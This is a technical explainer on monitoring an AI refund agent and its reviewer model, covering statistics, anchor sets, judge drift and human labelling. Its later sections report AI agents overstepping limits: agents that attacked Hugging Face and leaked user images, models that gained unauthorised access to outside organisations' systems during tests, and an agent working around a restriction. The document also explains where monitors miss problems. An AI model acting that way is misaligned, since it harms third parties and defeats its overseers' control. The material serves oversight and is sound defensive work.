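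The agent got better at both kinds of case, but its overall error rate rose from 8% to 9.6% because the share of disputed cases doubled. Standardisation removes this effect by applying the current error rates to the old mix:

standardised error rate = sum over task types of (share in the ordinary week × current error rate)

Here that is 0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 18%, or 6.8%. With the old mix of work, the error rate would have fallen by 1.2 points. The new mix then added 2.8 points. Doing the sum in the other order gives slightly different figures. At the old error rates, the new mix would have produced an overall error rate of 11%, so the mix added 3 points and the agent's improvement removed 1.4. Both answers are correct. They differ because an improvement on disputed cases lowers the overall error rate more when there are more of those cases. The shop only needs to pick one order and keep to it.

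The shop sees flag rates rather than true error rates, but it can standardise those too. If the reviewer is equally accurate on both types, the flag rate at the old mix is 9.4%, compared with 10.2% in an ordinary week, which is enough to dismiss the idea that the agent got much worse. Confirming the improvement with human labels would take far longer. At 200 labels a week, the shop would need about 17 weeks of labels before the change and 17 after for a 50% chance of detecting a 1.2-point fall in the error rate.

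Standardisation doesn't work for a type of task that didn't exist before. If the shop starts selling gift cards and they make up 10% of this week's refunds, their share in the old reference mix is zero, so the standardised rate leaves out every mistake the agent makes on them. The shop should report the new type separately until it has enough history to choose a new reference mix.

Cases can also get harder within a category. During a courier strike, the disputed group might fill up with parcels that never arrived, which are harder to judge than cracked kettles. The error rate for disputed cases would rise, and so would the standardised rate, wrongly suggesting that the agent had got worse. Finer categories help, but splitting 200 labels across 20 categories leaves only about ten in each.

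The definitions of the categories must also stay fixed. Suppose someone reclassifies 1,000 borderline cases, 10% of them bad, from routine to disputed. The error rate falls from 5% to 4.3% in the routine group and from 20% to 16.7% in the disputed group, although no decisions have changed. The standardised rate falls to 6.8%, the same figure as when the agent really improved. A fixed rule, such as whether the customer has contested an earlier reply, is therefore safer than letting a model sort the cases. In Tempest-Walters's framework, the judge model grades each case's risk level. If a team let its reviewer assign task types in the same way, a new reviewer could change the recorded mix of tasks.

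### Matching the alarm to a log of changes

If the flag rate is still high after standardising, the next step is to check a log of everything that changed. The log should list each new model version, prompt edit, tool update and policy change, with the date and the share of cases affected. It should also list changes to the reviewer.

The alarm usually comes some time after the change, so the shop has to work out when the change happened. A CUSUM chart gives a rough date, because the sum begins to climb soon after the change. If the alarm goes off in week 12 and the sum was last at zero in week 9, the shop should look first at what happened around week 10.

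Recording the model's name isn't enough to tell whether an agent has changed. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that the underlying model weights didn't change in the Claude Code episode. A log of who received each change would have been more useful. Anthropic reports that the caching bug affected Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, while the later prompt edit also affected Opus 4.7. A drop in quality on Opus 4.7 could therefore have come from the prompt edit but not from the caching bug.

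The shop can create this kind of comparison by giving a new prompt to a random half of its cases. Both halves then have the same mix of work and the same reviewer in the same week. If the new prompt raises the error rate from 8% to 12%, the reviewer should flag about 12.8% of cases in the half with the new prompt and 10.2% in the other, a difference of more than four standard errors after one week. The shop still needs human labels from both halves, in case the new prompt changes the agent's writing style in a way that affects the reviewer.

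An empty change log doesn't rule out a change in the agent, because the model's provider may have caused it. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three infrastructure bugs that intermittently made Claude's responses worse between August and early September 2025. A customer's log of its own changes would not have included these bugs.

### Running stored tasks again

The shop can also test the agent directly by giving the old and new versions the same stored tasks. A change in the work can't explain any difference between their results.

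One way to compare the old and new versions of the agent is to run both on 500 random cases from before the alarm, using the inputs stored in the original decision records. If both get the same 30 cases wrong, the old version gets another 10 wrong, and the new version another 30, their error rates are 8% and 12%. The 4-point difference is about three standard errors because both versions worked on the same cases. It would be only about two if each version had a separate set of 500 cases.

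People need to judge only the cases where the two versions made different choices. Where both made the same choice, both are right or both are wrong, so the case doesn't affect the difference in how often they are right. If they chose differently in 70 of the 500 cases, judging those takes about three and a half hours. People who use this shortcut compare only the choices, so they will miss cases where a version makes the right choice but tells the customer something false.

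An agent's run can rarely be repeated exactly. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) explains that model output can vary even at settings meant to remove randomness, that tools read data that has since changed, and that retries alter how often a step runs. *AgentAssay* (2026) gives this variation as the reason agents need statistical tests for regressions. A single case that the agent got right last month and wrong today is therefore weak evidence that the agent has changed.

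*Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Vispute and Kadam, 2026) proposes a "mock replay" to keep the data constant. The new version of the agent receives the tool results recorded during the original run, and software compares its conclusions with the old ones at each step. Vispute and Kadam plan to try this on 50 incidents handled by an agent that diagnoses IT faults, but haven't reported results.

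Replay becomes difficult when the new version does something the old one didn't. If it looks up the courier's record, there is no stored result to return, so the shop needs a test copy of its database as it was at the time. Stored customer replies answer the old agent's questions, so if the new agent asks something else, a person or a model has to play the customer.

Replay can also test a specific repair. Chawla and Koul's software returns recorded results for some steps and runs the rest with new code. They tried it on six recorded incidents, including a refund whose amount came from the order number. In all six, the test failed on the faulty code and passed on the repaired version. Replaying every step from the record gave the same result for both versions, because the repaired tool never ran. The incidents were short and used simulated models, and each recording tested only one input.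 When Chawla and Koul made 192 small alterations to the repaired tools, no test built from the recordings could have caught 110 of them. Replaying a handful of old incidents can therefore show that known faults haven't returned, but not that the agent is as good as before.

A set made up of past failures can also make an unchanged agent appear to improve. If the shop stores 100 cases that the agent got wrong, and the agent gets cases like these wrong 60% of the time, running the same agent again would appear to fix about 40 of them. The comparison needs randomly selected cases or fresh runs of both versions.

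It is worth running the old version again even though its original decisions are on record. If it now does worse on the same data, something that the shop's version number doesn't track has changed, perhaps at the provider. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recorder for agent runs, treats running a prompt again a month later as a new experiment because models hosted by a provider can drift. If the provider has withdrawn the old model, the shop can only use the recorded decisions for comparison.

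Many teams will want to run stored tasks before a release instead of waiting for an alarm. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends running a frozen set of tests whenever the model, prompt or reference documents change, and having the tests check for broken rules instead of different wording. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) gives similar advice for industrial control. It adds that an update is more likely to break the output format than to worsen the reasoning, and that a broken format is easier to detect automatically. The refund shop could avoid a long search by checking the format first.

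### Using an anchor set to test the reviewer

An anchor set shows changes in the reviewer alone, because neither the agent nor the customers can affect it. The shop should expect small differences between any two readings of the set and look for a larger shift.

Tempest-Walters gives a parallel from medicine. Early cholesterol tests contained so much error and bias that researchers couldn't validly compare populations until the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention gave more than 500 laboratories a common reference method. An anchor set gives the shop a common reference for comparing this month's reviewer with last month's.

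The refund shop can build its anchor set from five weeks of ordinary human labels, which contain about 80 bad decisions and 920 sound ones. Having the reviewer judge all 1,000 again costs $20. It should flag about 46 of the sound cases if its specificity is 0.95, and about 74 if it is 0.92. The flag rate is most sensitive to specificity, so it makes sense to use mostly sound cases. With only 80 bad cases, though, the set would reveal only a large change in sensitivity. The shop should also keep the anchors out of any work on the reviewer's prompt, or the reviewer may improve only on those cases.

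The reviewer can give stable verdicts on the anchors and still become less accurate on current work, because the anchors contain decisions by an older version of the agent. Only fresh human labels can show whether the reviewer misses more of the new version's mistakes.

### Separating the two causes automatically

Li built a monitor that combines anchors with regular review and gives an explicit answer about which one changed. It works in four steps.

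1. A cheap reviewer model scores every item, and a strong one, which costs eight times as much per call, scores a sample. In the main setup, the sample is 30%.
2. The software combines the two sets of scores by prediction-powered inference and tests for a fall in quality with e-values. It runs a separate test for each combination of topic and scoring criterion.
3. After every fifth item, the strong reviewer judges a randomly chosen anchor again. Another e-value test checks whether the gap between its scores and the human labels has changed in either direction.
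4. If the test on current work raises an alarm, the monitor waits for a set number of further items before blaming the product. This gives the anchors time to show whether the reviewer changed.

The two alarms lead to one of three verdicts:

| Alarm on current work | Alarm on anchors | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | No change |
| No | Yes | The reviewer changed |
| Yes | Yes, earlier or within the waiting window | The reviewer changed |
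| Yes | No, or only after the window | The product changed |

Li simulated a mild decline that affected one criterion in one topic. A test on the pooled scores never detected it, even when the strong reviewer scored 30% of items. Testing each topic separately at the same sampling rate detected it in about 70% of runs.

Li's "product changed" verdict can mean that either the agent or the cases it handles changed, because harder cases can also lower the scores. The refund shop would have to standardise the scores for the task mix before attributing a drop to the agent.

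### What Li's tests found

Li ran the monitor on streams of 1,200 assistant replies, with a change after item 300, and repeated each test 60 times. In one test, the strong reviewer changed from gemini-3.1-pro to the slightly more lenient gemini-3.5-flash. With 200 anchors and a re-judgement after every fifth item, the monitor identified the change in all 60 runs. With 50 anchors and a re-judgement after every twentieth item, it identified the change in only four. Both the number of anchors and the frequency of re-judgement differed, so the comparison doesn't show which mattered more.

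Detection typically took about 500 items, or roughly 100 re-judged anchors. The refund agent makes 500 decisions in about eight hours. However, the shop would probably need more than 100 re-judgements, because pass-or-fail verdicts contain less information than scores on several criteria.

Switching the reviewer to gemini-3.5-flash was a fairly easy test of attribution. The new reviewer was more lenient, and the alarm on current work responds only to falling scores, so the switch was unlikely to set it off. Switching to a stricter prompt was a harder test, because it lowered the scores and could make a healthy product look worse. The monitor correctly attributed the change to the reviewer in 91 of 120 runs with a waiting window of 50 items, and in 110 of 120 with a window of 300.

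In half of those 120 runs, the product had also got worse. Li counts "the reviewer changed" as correct in these runs too, because a changed reviewer makes the other alarm unreliable. A team that stopped investigating after that verdict would miss a real decline, so teams should repair or recalibrate the reviewer and then test the product again.

The monitor was less reliable when only the product had declined. It correctly attributed the decline to the product in 41 of 60 runs, detected no change in 17 and wrongly attributed the decline to the reviewer in two. Too few anchors can lead the monitor to attribute a change in the reviewer to the product instead. This happened for 48 of 60 simulated changes that affected only the reviewer, when the monitor used 50 anchors, infrequent re-judging and a short waiting window.

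Li also compared methods for detecting a change in the anchors. The e-value test raised false alarms in 3% of streams where nothing had changed, compared with 75% for the rolling 5% test. A traditional change detector, adjusted to keep false alarms below 10%, found the switch to gemini-3.5-flash in only 8% of runs.

The main setup cost about 64% as much as having the strong reviewer score every item. The longer waiting window that produced 110 correct verdicts raised the cost to 68–71%. At the refund shop, where a full review costs $200 a week, that would save about $60 a week. Reviewing everything and re-judging the anchors once a week is simpler and probably better value there. The mixed design makes more sense for a company with millions of decisions.

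Li repeated the tests on summaries without adjusting the settings. The stricter prompt lowered scores more than it had in the original tests, and the monitor identified the reviewer as the cause in all 120 runs with the long window. However, nobody has tested the method on agents' decision logs, where the reviewer has to follow a sequence of actions.

Anchor labels can also go out of date. If the shop cuts its refund window from 30 days to 14, a reviewer that applies the new rule will disagree with old human labels and seem to have changed. Storing the old policy text with each anchor solves this problem, but it doesn't help if people's idea of a good decision changes. Li recommends periodically relabelling the anchors by the current standard. The shop should do this on a known date and have the current reviewer judge the relabelled anchors straight away to get a new baseline.

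### A new version that gave almost everything the same score

Upgrading to a newer reviewer doesn't guarantee better judgement. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) compared four MiniMax releases and four sizes of Qwen3 as judges. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) reports that the only dependable gain in accuracy came from moving from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next size up.

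Zhang and Yang tested the common assumption that newer judges are stricter. They had old and new versions of three open models score the same machine-learning research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on weak proposals but more lenient on strong ones, so much of the change did not show in its average score.

After the upgrade from Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2, the new version gave 93% of 300 proposals the same score, and 59% of the proposals in the top 30% changed. Some of that turnover was chance, since 38% of the old version's top group changed when it scored the proposals a second time. The new version failed at turning its assessments into scores. It still wrote specific reasons for each proposal, and its lists of defects distinguished good proposals from flawed ones better than the old version's did.

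Someone who read a few of the new version's explanations would probably have approved the upgrade. The average score wouldn't have revealed the problem either, because it only made the new version look more lenient. Rewording the prompt restored part of the spread in scores, and the spread didn't collapse on code reviews after the same upgrade. The refund shop therefore has to use its own records and prompt to test a new reviewer.

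Zhang and Yang propose a check of about 200 model calls on a small anchor set that includes both good and flawed cases. It looks for three problems in this order:

| Problem | Sign | Action |
|---|---|---|
| The new version barely separates good cases from flawed ones | More than half of the scores are identical, or the average gap between good and flawed cases is under 0.3 standard deviations | Don't use it |
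| The new version ranks cases differently | The two versions' rankings differ more than either version's do when it scores the cases twice | Score old cases again, or keep the old version |
| The scores have moved up or down | More than 10% of accept-or-reject decisions change, but the ranking is stable | Recalibrate with the anchors |

At the refund shop, having each version judge 50 anchors twice would take 200 calls and cost $4. That sample is large enough to detect a collapse like Mistral's, but far too small to detect a three-point change in specificity.

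Zhang and Yang set the thresholds after seeing results from the three open models, then applied them to the change from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5. The check recommended recalibration. The anchors correctly showed a change but badly understated its size. On the 48 anchors, GPT-5.5 was stricter by 0.45 standard deviations and changed 12.5% of accept-or-reject decisions, while on 220 other proposals it was stricter by 0.73 standard deviations and changed 33%. Recalibrating with the anchors reduced the 33% to 19%.

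### Replacing a reviewer without breaking the record

A planned replacement of the reviewer is easier to handle than an unannounced one, because the shop can still use the old reviewer. Suppose the new reviewer has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.97, both better than before. At an error rate of 8%, its flag rate is 9.2%, compared with 10.2% for the old reviewer. If the shop hadn't prepared for the switch, this drop would look like an improvement in the agent.

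1. *Test the new reviewer on the anchors and planted errors.* If it barely separates bad decisions from sound ones, the shop stops here.
2. *Run both reviewers in parallel.* For four weeks, both read the same 10,000 decisions a week, which costs an extra $800. The usual 200 human labels a week serve both. The shop can also label a random 100 of the decisions on which the two disagree, to learn which reviewer is right more often.
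3. *Have the new reviewer judge old records.* Re-judging six months in full costs $5,200. A random 1,000 decisions from each week costs $520, but the standard error of each weekly flag rate rises from 0.3 points to 0.9.
4. *Restate the series.* The shop redraws the old flag rates with the new reviewer's verdicts, keeps the original line beside them and marks the date of the switch.
5. *Reset the alarm.* For the new reviewer, the control limits in an ordinary week are about 8.3% and 10.0%.

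It is tempting to skip the old records and simply subtract one point from every earlier flag rate. But the difference between the reviewers depends on how many decisions are bad:

| Error rate | Old reviewer's flag rate | New reviewer's flag rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 7.6% | 6.1% | 1.5 points |
| 8% | 10.2% | 9.2% | 1.0 point |
| 12% | 12.8% | 12.2% | 0.6 points |

Subtracting one point would therefore underrate the agent in its good weeks and overrate it in its bad ones.

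The shop's past PPI++ estimates don't need the same repair. Each used human labels from its own week, so it is still right on average. The new reviewer's verdicts could make the estimates more precise, though.

If the provider withdraws the old reviewer without warning, the shop cannot run the two reviewers in parallel. It can still have the new reviewer judge stored records and compare its verdicts with the old ones, provided it kept both the records and the old verdicts. Running an open-weight reviewer itself avoids this risk, because nobody else can withdraw the model. The shop should not upgrade the agent during a parallel run, because the human labels from those weeks would be split between two versions of the agent, leaving fewer for measuring how accurately the new reviewer judges each one.

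## What human reviewers add and how to divide the work

At the refund shop, people label 200 decisions a week, which takes ten hours at three minutes each. They also handle the cases the reviewer model flags, update its criteria and decide what to do if the agent gets worse. These tasks need different cases, and combining them can spoil the results. For example, someone who has just read a verdict to settle a complaint can no longer label that decision independently.

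### Five tasks for people

*Labelling a sample* measures the agent's error rate and the reviewer model's accuracy. A person labels randomly drawn cases without seeing the reviewer model's verdicts.

*Settling flagged cases* corrects individual decisions. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, documentation for developers, warns that a flag means the agent's actions need review, not that the agent disobeyed its instructions. At the shop, 460 of the 1,020 weekly flags are false alarms. Reading all the flagged cases takes 51 hours and finds 560 bad decisions, or one every five and a half minutes. The reviewer also passed 240 bad decisions, but finding each of these would take nearly two hours because they are spread among 8,980 unflagged cases. People who want to correct refund decisions should therefore read the flagged cases.

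In *searching passed decisions*, the reader looks for kinds of error that nobody has described yet, ignoring the checklist and picking odd cases, such as very long ones or those with an unusual tool call. This can't give an error rate, but it can supply new criteria. Chetan Arora of Monash University, quoted in The Indian Express, expects current monitoring to miss slow, persistent behaviour that never looks dramatic, as well as the use of authorised tools for unintended purposes. The refund agent that keeps asking for one more photograph is a mild example of the slow behaviour.

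*Revising the criteria* turns these discoveries into rules. If two careful people disagree about whether the agent should ask for a second photograph when the first is slightly blurred, the shop's policy probably needs a sentence covering that case. Arora similarly points out that when a company never specifies what an agent may do, its monitoring has no rule to check against. A new criterion also changes the reviewer, so the shop has to run the anchor set again.

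*Deciding on rollback or narrower authority* uses the results of the other four. Rollback suits a fault that appeared with a known change, while narrower authority suits one whose cause is unknown or that the shop can't repair quickly. In an ordinary week, the shop's 2,000 disputed refunds contain 400 of the 800 bad decisions. If people took over all the disputed cases at three minutes each, they would need 100 hours a week. At $25 per bad decision, they would save up to $10,000, or $100 per hour of work, depending on how many mistakes they made themselves.

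Human review can cost more than the models. The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed* cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight made up 70% to 75% of the variable running costs of a bank's customer-service agent, compared with 20% to 25% for tokens. Its author, an executive at the database company MongoDB, wants banks to collect evidence on whether each human checkpoint catches serious problems or only adds delay. He would place checkpoints according to customer impact, the money at risk, uncertainty and whether the action is reversible.

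### Where 200 labels belong

Spending all 200 labels on flagged decisions would turn up many bad ones, since more than half of those are bad, and would give a good estimate of how many flags are correct. But it would not measure how many bad decisions the reviewer model misses. If the model began to miss 480 a week instead of 240, the labels on flagged decisions could look exactly the same.

Labels from both groups give an error rate if the shop weights each group by its size, as in the stratified sample of high-value refunds. The precision depends on how the shop divides the labels:

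| Labels on flagged decisions | Labels on passed decisions | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| About 20 (random draw) | About 180 | 1.9 points, or 1.6 with the verdicts used |
| 52 | 148 | 1.4 points |
| 100 | 100 | 1.5 points |
| 150 | 50 | 2.1 points |
| 200 | 0 | No estimate possible |

The best way to divide labels among groups is Neyman allocation, which gives each group labels in proportion to its size multiplied by the standard deviation of its labels. If a share *p* of a group's labels are "bad" and the rest are "sound", the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)).

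Among flagged decisions, *p* is 55% and the standard deviation is 0.498, so size times standard deviation is 1,020 × 0.498, or 508. Among passed decisions, *p* is 2.7% and the standard deviation is 0.161, which gives 8,980 × 0.161, or 1,448. The flagged group therefore gets 508 / (508 + 1,448), or 26%, of the 200 labels, which is 52.

The passed group gets most of the labels because it is nearly nine times as large as the flagged group, so a small error in estimating its share of bad decisions has a big effect on the total. This outweighs the greater uncertainty about each flagged case, which is almost equally likely to be bad or sound.

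In a typical week, about 29 of the 52 flagged cases and about four of the 148 passed cases are bad. The estimated share of bad decisions is then (1,020 × 29/52 + 8,980 × 4/148) / 10,000, or 8.1%. A plain random sample without verdicts would need about 385 labels to reach the same precision.

The shop has to guess the two shares in advance from earlier weeks, but a rough guess is enough. Labelling anywhere from 30 to 80 flagged cases keeps the standard error below 1.5 points. The estimate also stays right on average if the reviewer changes, because the labels come from the same week as the verdicts. If the reviewer caught 90% of bad decisions instead of 70%, more of the labels would go to the flagged group, 82 in all, and the standard error would fall to 1.0 points.

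In one week's sample, only four bad decisions are expected among the 148 passed cases, too few to show much about which errors the reviewer misses. Each one stands for about 61 others, so finding one more or one fewer changes the estimate by 0.6 points. Over ten weeks the shop would collect about 40, enough to look for patterns.

If people already settle all 1,020 flags, the shop could reuse those decisions and put all 200 labels on passed cases, which would cut the standard error to 1.0 points. However, those people have seen the verdicts. If they wrongly confirmed a quarter of the 460 false alarms, the estimate would be 1.15 points too high, which is more than the chance error the shop had removed.

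### Letting earlier labels choose the next ones

Dividing cases into only two groups is crude. A case that the reviewer only just passed is probably more uncertain than a plain return, so it should have a higher chance of being read by a human. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for learning these chances as labels come in.

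The method chooses cases for human labelling with equal probability until it has 30 labels. After that, it uses the labels collected so far to predict how uncertain the human label is for a case, given its judge scores, and sets the chance that a person labels the case in proportion to that uncertainty. The estimate weights each label by one divided by its chance of selection and also uses the judges' scores on the unlabelled cases.

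The relevant uncertainty is about what the human reviewer would decide, not whether the judges disagree. Models with a shared blind spot may agree that a wrongful payment was correct, and a team that sent people only disputed verdicts would never catch that error. The method also gives every case a minimum chance of selection, which limits how much weight any one case can carry. A refund with a 0.5% chance of selection counts as 200 refunds if selected, so a single bad one would raise the weekly estimate by two points.

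Gao and colleagues tested the method with three judges on Chatbot Arena preference votes, misinformation and the political leaning of news articles. On Chatbot Arena, it needed about 870 human labels to narrow the range of plausible values to 10 percentage points, 21% fewer than the roughly 1,100 needed by the strongest rival method. The ranges are confidence sequences, so a team can check them after every label and stop labeling once they are narrow enough. The ranges are wider when the judges are poor, but they remain valid.

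However, the guarantee assumes that cases are independent and come from a distribution that doesn't change. A shop that monitors its agent because conditions change can't assume this over a whole year. It would have to start a new estimate at regular intervals or after each known change, and a sudden change within an interval would still violate the assumption.

*Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Brawand, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) presents another method, which also chooses which models should read each case. It is designed for monitoring medical AI, where a hospital might have a cheap triage model and an expensive specialised one. The method sends each case to the models whose answers are worth their cost, then requests human labels where the most uncertainty remains. On synthetic data and three healthcare tasks, its confidence intervals were 10% to 40% narrower than those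 from active sampling with one model, at budgets where the choice of model mattered. Elsewhere it only matched the better existing method.

Narrowing the interval by 10% is equivalent to collecting about a quarter more labels, and narrowing it by 40% is equivalent to collecting nearly three times as many. But the method first needs a set of cases that people have fully labelled and all the models have read. The refund shop spends only $200 a week on its reviewer, so it has little to gain from choosing between models. The fixed division into 52 and 148 takes one line of code and provides a large part of the benefit. Adaptive selection makes more sense for a hospital, where each label takes a clinician's time.

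### What happens when people see the verdict first

All these calculations treat the human label as correct, but people who see the reviewer's verdict before they decide may simply follow it, a tendency known as automation bias. Article 14 of the EU AI Act names automation bias and requires that the people who oversee a high-risk AI system be able to stay aware of this bias.

Suppose the shop's labellers accept a quarter of the reviewer's verdicts that they would otherwise have rejected. They pass 60 of the 240 bad decisions that the reviewer missed and mark as bad 115 of the 460 sound ones that it wrongly flagged. The agent's error rate appears to be 8.6% instead of 8%, a difference nobody would notice. But the reviewer's sensitivity appears to rise from 70% to 79%, and its specificity from 95% to 96%. If the reviewer becomes harsher and wrongly flags 8% of sound decisions, the error rate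 measured from the human labels rises to 9.2%, although the agent hasn't changed, because the labels are no longer independent of the reviewer.

How strongly people defer to a reviewer model that reads agents' logs is unclear, and it probably varies between teams. The shop can measure it on its own staff with a test that takes five hours. Four weeks of blind labels contain roughly 100 cases in which the reviewer model was wrong. People who haven't seen these cases label them again, with the model's wrong verdict shown for half of them. If they agree with the wrong verdict in 15 of the 50 cases where they can see it and 5 of the 50 where they can't, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

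People can also reject a correct warning. On June 27, 2026, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity by agents in a test. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), on-call staff investigated and decided that the test didn't need to stop. Two weeks later, agents from the test attacked Hugging Face. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026), which reports on a lawsuit by the state of California, says that OpenAI had thought the activity was part of a test of the agents' capabilities. Calling the decision careless because of the attack would be outcome bias, but the case shows that an alert achieves little if the person who receives it has no rule for what to do. The Indian Express reports that METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI, lists wrongful clearance by a human reviewer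 among the ways that monitoring can fail.

Fatigue is easier to check because it needs no extra labels. If the shop shuffles the week's 200 cases, the first and second halves of each labelling session should each contain about 16% bad decisions. After three months, each half has 1,300 labels in total. If readers marked 16% of cases as bad in the first half and 12% in the second, the difference would be nearly three standard errors, and would suggest that tired readers miss about a quarter of the bad decisions they would otherwise find. Shuffling also hides which cases the reviewer flagged. A person who read 148 passed cases in a row would see a bad decision only once every 37 cases, and might stop expecting them.

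### Two blind readings

The usual remedy for mistakes by individual human reviewers is to have two people judge the same case separately, without seeing the reviewer model's verdict or each other's answers. A third person settles any disagreement, and the result is compared with the model's verdict only after that.

When two people review the same conversations, their results can also be used to estimate how many defects both missed. In the food-ordering study, one annotator found defects in 15 conversations and the other in 9, with 8 in common, so the first found 8 of the second's 9. If the first annotator found the same share (89%) of all conversations with defects, there were 15 / 0.89, or about 17. Biologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to count animals. It assumes that what one person misses doesn't depend on what the other misses, so if both tend to overlook the same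 hard cases, the true total is higher.

Mistakenly marking sound decisions as bad also matters when errors are rare. If about 90% of decisions are sound, a labeller who finds every bad decision but wrongly marks 1% of the sound ones as bad adds 0.9 percentage points to the measured error rate. More labels from the same person won't remove this bias.

Reading all 200 cases twice would take 20 hours. Reading only 100 cases, each twice, would keep the shop within ten hours but raise the standard error from 1.4 to 2.0 points. A reasonable compromise is to read all 200 once and a random 50 of them a second time each week, which adds two and a half hours, plus any time spent resolving disagreements. The compromise also includes double-reading all the anchors, because every later check of the reviewer depends on them.

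### How OpenAI reviews its own coding agents

OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal coding agents divides the work on a much larger scale. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), a reviewer built on GPT-5.4 Thinking reads each completed session, including the agent's reasoning, tool calls and tool results. Within 30 minutes of the session ending, it assigns a category and severity level, and it alerts a human team to suspicious cases.

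In five months, the system reviewed tens of millions of sessions. No real conversation reached the highest severity level, which is meant for behavior such as coherent scheming against the user. About 1,000 reached the moderate level, many of them because OpenAI staff had deliberately provoked the agents. That is about seven alerts a day, compared with 146 flags a day at the refund shop, so OpenAI's teams can investigate each one. One alert led OpenAI to rewrite an instruction that had encouraged an agent to work around a restriction, which made such incidents rarer but didn't end them.

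Less than 0.1% of the traffic goes unreviewed, but that could still be thousands of sessions in every ten million. These sessions come mainly from custom or local setups, which may well differ from the rest.

The evidence on accuracy is weaker than the evidence on coverage. OpenAI reports that the reviewer flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, as well as others that might have gone unnoticed. But employees can only report what they notice. At the refund shop, the same check would compare flags with complaints, and customers have little reason to complain about refunds they shouldn't have received, so a reviewer could pass the check while missing every wrongful payment. A small number of reports is also weak evidence. Even if 20 reports were a random sample of all misbehaviour, a reviewer that flagged all 20 could still be missing up to 14% of cases.

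OpenAI acknowledges that it can't yet confidently measure how much the reviewer misses in real traffic. Having people label random sessions wouldn't solve this if serious misses are rare. If one in 10,000 passed sessions contained a serious miss, people would have to read about 30,000 of them for a 95% chance of seeing one. OpenAI therefore points to deliberate tests, which work like planted errors. The reviewer got a perfect score on one such test, in which an agent tried to sabotage code, but IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI considers this test easier than real use in several respects.

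### What people found in old logs, and how late

The incidents that came to light later in 2026 show how long a problem can go unnoticed in a log. Most happened during tests and training, so they don't show how well the March system works on ordinary coding sessions.

OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents only after Hugging Face had disclosed it. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) dates the first related activity to May, the start of the main attack to July 8 and the discovery to July 20. The discovery came 23 days after an alert that staff had dismissed.

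Working out the full extent of the agents' activity took much longer. *Exclusive-OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity* (Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz, 2026) reported on September 25 that OpenAI was still trying to do so, and had disclosed that day that its agents had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users. By September 26, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of agent activity that might have affected them, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). Reuters' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity* reports that about 50 petabytes of data are under review. The Indian Express reports that the search costs more than $500,000 a day and uses AI to sift the records. California's lawsuit, filed on November 16, alleges that OpenAI lost control of agents in at least 80 incidents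 and had made 27 of them public. No court has ruled on these claims.

*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Anthropic searched its logs of 141,006 test runs after hearing about the Hugging Face attack, and found that its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The review began on July 23 and identified all three incidents by the next day, although the earliest dated from April. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach hadn't noticed anything.

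The three incidents involved only six runs, so a random sample of 200 would almost certainly have missed them all. For three months, nobody thought to search for them. Anthropic then found them within two days because it knew to look for signs that a model had reached the internet from a test that was supposed to be sealed off. Anthropic says that real-time monitoring and more thorough reading of transcripts could have revealed the problem sooner.

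Sometimes the log itself fails. In November 2025, a change to OpenAI's software left one service unable to publish audit records for the company's developer platform. OpenAI explains in its incident report that a separate fault had disrupted the monitoring and that no alarm existed for a drop in the number of records. It learned of the gap from a customer in February 2026. These records covered account activity, not agents' decisions, but a daily count would catch the same fault in either kind of log.

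### A schedule with response rules

The refund shop could combine all this into the following routine. The limits come from the control charts and the error-rate estimate, with a baseline error rate of 8%.

| When | Work | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Daily | Compare the log with the payment company's statement. Have the reviewer model read the day's decisions. Settle flags on high-value refunds, about nine a day. | If records are missing, repair the log before trusting the flag rate. If the flag rate exceeds 12.6%, read 20 of the day's flags. |
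| Weekly | Label 52 flagged and 148 passed decisions without seeing the verdicts, 50 of the 200 twice. Run the anchor set. Count reversals within 14 days. | If the flag rate leaves the range from 9.3% to 11.1%, check the task mix, the change log and the anchors. If the estimated error rate exceeds 12.3%, undo the latest change to the agent or pass disputed refunds to people. |
| Quarterly | Run the planted-error test. Relabel the anchors. Spend a day searching passed decisions for new kinds of error. Review the criteria and the 60-day reversals. | If the reviewer catches fewer than half of the copies with one kind of error, write a fixed rule for that error or send such cases to people. |
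| After each change | For the agent, keep the old version available and label 200 decisions from each version. For the reviewer, run the anchors and planted errors first. | If the new agent's error rate is more than 4 points higher, roll it back. If the new reviewer barely separates bad cases from sound ones, keep the old one. |

The weekly limit of 12.3% is set so that 52 checks a year carry a 5% risk of a false alarm. If the rate rose to 12% and stayed there, the weekly figure would exceed the limit in only about two weeks out of five, so the shop also needs the slower tests that add up evidence over time. AWS recommends alerts for persistent negative trends as well as for crossed thresholds, and warns against reacting to single dips.

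Labelling, double reading and settling high-value flags take about 16 hours a week. Settling the remaining flags takes another 48 hours, which the shop can reduce by starting with the largest refunds.

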